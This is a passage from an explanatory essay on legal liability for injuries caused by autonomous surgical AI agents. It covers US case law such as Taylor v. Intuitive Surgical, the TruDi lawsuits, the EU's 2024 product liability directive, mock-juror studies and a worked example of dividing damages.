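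American patients may also be unable to bring the claim at all. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an older device don't have this general protection. Whether a patient can sue the manufacturer could therefore depend on how the FDA reviewed the device.

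### Who must receive a warning

The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) concerns warnings about the da Vinci robot, which was used to remove Fred Taylor's prostate in 2008. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal surgeries. Because of his weight, his surgeon didn't tilt him steeply.

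The surgeon had done two robotic prostate operations supervised by an experienced colleague, which was all the hospital required. Taylor was his first patient without that supervision. Experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot. Taylor suffered a torn rectal wall, followed by kidney and breathing failure, and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later.

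The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled before trial. The jury found that Intuitive hadn't been negligent in warning the surgeon. But the trial judge had declined to tell the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, so the Washington Supreme Court set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial.

Intuitive had relied on the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which a manufacturer fulfils its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient. The court replied that a doctor isn't an intermediary between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital owned the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so it needed to know the dangers itself. The court also held that manufacturers are strictly liable for inadequate warnings to hospitals, so a patient needn't prove that the manufacturer was careless.

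Intuitive could still argue that the surgeon's negligence was a *superseding cause*, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The court allowed the jury to consider this defence because the surgeon had gone ahead despite very specific warnings.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but dissented because she thought only the hospital could sue if Intuitive failed to give one. Her view follows the usual rule that people can't enforce duties owed to someone else, but it would make the duty much less useful, since patients suffer the injuries the warning is supposed to prevent.

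Lawyers who defend manufacturers disliked the decision. Yeary (2017) called it "bizarre" and said the separate duty to hospitals had no precedent. The law firm Morrison Foerster considered it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. Both had their clients' interests to consider, but the decision is still the law in only one state.

The gallbladder case reverses Taylor's facts, because the manufacturer warned the hospital but the warning never reached the surgeon. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the warning is supposed to reach the doctor, so notifying only the hospital may not have been enough. The manufacturer could argue that the hospital controlled access to the agent and was the obvious recipient. A cautious manufacturer would warn both and also display the warning when the surgeon selected the task.

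### The TruDi lawsuits

Even if a patient can point to a defect, they must prove that it caused the injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation from February 2026, describes two lawsuits in which causation is the main dispute. They concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi advises surgeons but doesn't operate, so it isn't an autonomous clinical agent.

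Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation with the system in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one in May 2023. Both allege that the operation damaged a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and led to a stroke. Ralph alleges that TruDi misled her surgeon about the position of his instruments. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent wanted the AI as a marketing tool, accepted a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology, and ignored a warning from the surgeon, a paid Acclarent consultant who performed both operations.

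The allegations are unproven, and Acclarent denies them. It says it distributed TruDi but didn't design or make it. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. Reuters couldn't verify the claims or determine whether the surgeon gave the warning, partly because a court order keeps some material confidential.

Reports to the FDA of malfunctions and injuries rose after the AI was introduced, but the agency cautions that these reports can't be used alone to place blame. In about three years before the AI was introduced, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The reports are unconfirmed and often lack detail, and several can describe the same incident.

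They also don't show how many operations went well. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, a tenfold rise in reports would not be evidence that it had become more dangerous. Attention to the new software could also have prompted more reports. To show that the AI caused a particular stroke, an expert would need the data from that operation and would have to establish that the displayed position was wrong, that the AI caused the error, and that the surgeon relied on that position.

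The gallbladder patient would find part of this easier, because nobody would dispute that the agent cut the duct, whereas TruDi's makers can say that a surgeon's hand did the damage. She would still have to show that a defect caused the agent to choose that duct.

### The agent as a subordinate

An employer is *vicariously liable* for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If the surgeon is the hospital's employee, the hospital must pay for her negligence regardless of how the court views the agent. But many American surgeons are independent practitioners with hospital privileges, and a hospital isn't automatically liable for them.

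The doctrine is harder to apply to the agent itself, which has no employment contract and can't commit a legal wrong because it owes nobody a legal duty. A court or legislature would have to extend the rule by analogy. An expert group advising the European Commission proposed this in 2019, using the example of a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient even though the staff did everything right. The hospital would have to pay if a human doctor had made a comparable mistake, and the group saw no good reason to treat the patient worse because a machine made it.

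That argument is persuasive, and it means no one has to look for a defect. But the court would still need a standard for judging the machine's work. The group suggested comparing it with a human assistant's work until such machines outperform people, and with other machines' work after that. This could be awkward to apply to an agent that makes fewer mistakes than surgeons overall but occasionally makes one that no surgeon would.

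Under the *borrowed-servant rule*, liability for a worker moves from the usual employer to whoever borrows the worker and controls how the job is done. A hospital might argue that the surgeon had borrowed its agent for the operation. She chose the task and could stop the agent, but she didn't control how it told one duct from another. The manufacturer had more influence over that than the surgeon or the hospital did.

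The *captain-of-the-ship doctrine* goes further and makes the surgeon liable for assistants simply because she is in charge. It comes from a Pennsylvania case, McConnell v. Williams (1949), in which a hospital intern put too much silver nitrate into a newborn's eyes and the child lost the sight in one. Pennsylvania law then protected charitable hospitals from such lawsuits, so the family had little chance of compensation unless the obstetrician was liable.

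Many states later abolished that protection, which removed much of the reason for the doctrine. Courts also recognised that nurses and anaesthetists have their own training and duties, and that a surgeon can't supervise everything while operating. Texas rejected the doctrine in 1977. Wisconsin did so in 2001, in a case where nurses miscounted the pads used in a gallbladder removal and one remained inside the patient. The court refused to hold the surgeon, who hadn't been negligent, liable for the nurses' mistake.

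Ordinary negligence already covers a surgeon who supervises an agent badly. Reviving the doctrine for agents would only add liability for surgeons who supervised well, and they can't fix the software. Some courts might still be tempted to revive it, because the surgeon is easy to identify and the agent's work is closer to hers than counting pads is.

### The agent as a credentialed practitioner

If a hospital grants an agent privileges, a patient could argue that it did so carelessly. This claim, called *negligent credentialing*, is one form of *corporate negligence*, or carelessness by the hospital as an organisation. Washington's highest court adopted the doctrine of corporate negligence in 1984. In Taylor's case, the court recalled that hospitals are well placed to monitor their doctors, and that liability gives them a financial reason to make sure those doctors are competent.

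The patient must usually show that both the practitioner and the hospital were negligent. This raises the same problem as vicarious liability, because an agent can't be negligent in law. A court could instead ask whether the agent performed below the level that justified its privileges. The patient may also struggle to find out what the credentialing committee knew, because many states keep these committees' records confidential so that members can speak frankly.

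The gallbladder patient has better evidence than most, because the hospital had a written warning two weeks before the operation. Her lawyer could use that warning even if the agent is considered a tool rather than a practitioner, because a hospital that leaves dangerous equipment in service without telling its surgeons has been careless.

The committee also decides when a surgeon may work alone. In Taylor's case, the hospital required two supervised operations first, while two other Washington hospitals required three and four. A hospital with an agent would need to decide how many supervised operations a surgeon must complete before overseeing the agent alone, and a patient's lawyer could later argue that the number was too low.

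### The agent as a legal person

The agent itself could be liable only if the law made it a legal person, as it does with companies. The best reason to do so is that the patient would not have to work out whether to sue the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmers. She would sue the agent, which would have its own insurance or fund, and the others could argue later about how much each should contribute. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long term, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

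More than 150 specialists opposed the idea in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed it. The 2019 expert group thought legal personality unnecessary because the law could assign liability for the harm to existing people and companies. Those people and companies would have to supply all the agent's money anyway, which is why Bryson fears the agent would serve as a shell company.

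Compulsory insurance, like the insurance drivers carry, would give the patient most of the benefit of making the agent a legal person without changing its legal status. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

### European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether a company sells it alone or inside a robot. Under the old law, people disputed whether software counted as a product. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

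The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and EU countries have until 9 December to put them into national law. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products from before that date, so a robot first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* removed the gap by changing the date. An agent sold before 9 December 2026 generally stays under the old rules.

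A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the instructions, and the effect of any ability to go on learning. The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once she has made a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
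- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. The last one may help patients less than it appears to, because a patient who can show that a defect is likely has already proved much of the case. National courts will have to decide how likely a defect must be for the presumption to apply.

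A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may abolish this defence for certain products. A manufacturer that controls updates is also liable for defects the updates introduce and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

The surgeon's negligence doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the surgeon. A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's consent and puts it into service. A hospital could easily do this without realising if it retrained its agent on videos of its own operations.

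The directive leaves claims for the surgeon's or hospital's negligence to national law. The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over someone's fault in using or providing AI. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission approved the proposal's withdrawal in July 2025, according to its notice *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published that October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission's reason was "no foreseeable agreement".

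A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the manufacturer than the hospital that mislaid the warning. This seems backwards in the gallbladder case, because the hospital's mistake was simpler and probably worse.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, juries often decide malpractice cases, in which patients sue clinicians for negligence. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested a common legal opinion that doctors take a risk when they follow AI advice to depart from standard care. Each participant in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

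Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors lowered their risk of liability by accepting AI advice to give standard care. But when the AI recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Jurors seemed to consider the AI's advice as well as what doctors usually do.

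A study published in NEJM AI in 2025 looked at doctors who miss something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how it presented more than 1,300 laypeople with cases in which a radiologist had overlooked a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rates. The results for the brain bleed were as follows:

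| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56 per cent |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50 per cent |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33 per cent |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75 per cent |

The penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI was much larger than the benefit of sharing its mistake. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects people think of AI as magic and that seeing error rates reminds them it isn't.

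Penn State describes a later study by the same group on how the radiologist's workflow affects these judgments. The radiologist made the same error in both scenarios, but nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the scan had been reviewed twice.

These participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, see the patient and argue with each other. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also point out that court-appointed experts decide liability in some legal systems, so the judgments of American laypeople may not predict outcomes there. No study included a nurse who disagreed with the machine.

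If the results do apply to surgery, fear of lawsuits would discourage surgeons from stopping the agent when they have doubts, even though hospitals want them to. A surgeon who wrongly overrides the agent could face a jury that knows the agent was right, while one who goes along with its mistake can at least say that the agent made it too. The workflow study suggests a remedy, which is for the surgeon to mark the cystic duct on the screen before seeing the agent's choice. This would help her defence and give the patient a second opinion that the agent hadn't influenced.

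### Contracts and insurance

A contract can change who ultimately pays for an agent's error. In an *indemnity* clause, one party promises to reimburse another for certain losses, and in a *hold harmless* clause, it agrees not to seek compensation from the other. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described how sellers of hospital record software used such terms to avoid nearly all liability, even when their product may have contributed to a patient's injury. A hospital that signed similar terms for a surgical agent could have to pay for mistakes in software it isn't allowed to inspect.

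The patient hasn't signed this contract, so it generally can't stop her from suing the manufacturer. The European directive explicitly forbids contracts that limit the manufacturer's liability towards an injured person. Companies can still limit their liability to each other. For example, a robot maker may agree not to recover its losses from a small firm that supplies its vision software.

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that in most American states, healthcare providers remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. The American Medical Association objects to physicians bearing all the liability and wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand an AI tool's risks and prevent harm. Its policy since 2019 has also been that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for system failures and insure against them.

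This principle is sensible, although the association represents doctors, who would pay less under it. The principle doesn't always favour doctors, either. The manufacturer was best placed to measure how often the agent failed in inflamed tissue, the hospital to pass on the warning, and the surgeon to notice that this gallbladder was inflamed. Singer, who wants liability to fall on whoever has control, would likewise hold manufacturers responsible for defects in systems they design, train and update. He predicts that without clear rules, courts will fall back on blaming surgeons for outcomes they didn't cause.

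Anderson thinks Doctronic's malpractice insurance may be a sign that technology companies will accept some shared liability, and says Utah was considering such an arrangement. One company insuring low-risk prescription renewals is slight evidence for that. A policy doesn't determine who is liable, and it pays only up to its limit. Insurers could still have a useful influence, because if one refused to cover the agent's use on inflamed gallbladders, the hospital would have a strong reason to find out why.

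### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose a court sets the gallbladder patient's losses at 1,000,000 dollars. Assume that the hospital doesn't employ the surgeon, that no legal cap applies, and that neither the patient nor the nurse was at fault. The court assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the surgeon, 45 per cent to the hospital for mishandling the warning, and 25 per cent to the manufacturer for not warning the surgeon directly. These percentages are invented, and another jury could easily choose different ones.

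| Regime | Surgeon | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American state where each party pays only its own share | 300,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 |
| The same state, if premarket approval blocks the claim against the manufacturer | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| The same state, without that block, if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the manufacturer | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| EU country under the new directive, if the patient sues only the manufacturer and proves a defect | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

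The second row assumes that the court divides the whole award between the surgeon and the hospital in the same proportion as before. Some states might instead let the jury assign the manufacturer a share that the patient can't collect, which would leave her 250,000 dollars short.

In the European row, the manufacturer could ask the surgeon and hospital to contribute. If national law allowed this and the court used the same percentages, the manufacturer would recover 750,000 dollars, and each of the three would end up paying the same as in the first row. The patient would still be better off than in the American state, because she would have her money before they settled how to divide the bill, and she wouldn't lose part of it if one of them couldn't pay.

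If the hospital employed the surgeon, it would owe her share as well as its own, even if everyone acted exactly as before. In the first row, that would total 750,000 dollars.

Liability depends more on who read the warning. If the hospital had passed it on to the surgeon and she had used the agent anyway, her share might rise to 60 per cent or higher, and the manufacturer would argue, as Intuitive did, that her negligence was a superseding cause. If the agent had chosen the wrong duct in one inflamed gallbladder out of five in the manufacturer's own tests, and the manufacturer had warned only that it was "less reliable", most of the liability could move to the manufacturer. A screen that outlined the chosen duct would protect the manufacturer, since a surgeon who confirmed the outline would have approved that specific cut.

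The regimes differ most when nobody was careless, as in the half-second cut that no supervisor could have stopped. A negligence claim against the surgeon or the hospital would probably fail. In Europe, the patient could argue that the cut was an obvious malfunction, which would create a presumption that the agent was defective. The manufacturer would then owe the full million unless it rebutted that presumption or proved that nobody could have discovered the defect. In the United States, some courts would let a jury infer a defect from the malfunction, but the patient might get nothing if the agent had premarket approval.

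The European directive allows countries to set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate people injured by a defective product when nobody is liable under its rules. A small charge on each operation could pay for such a scheme. If an undiscoverable defect injured one patient in 10,000 and each injury cost a million dollars, the charge would be 100 dollars per operation, plus the cost of running the scheme.
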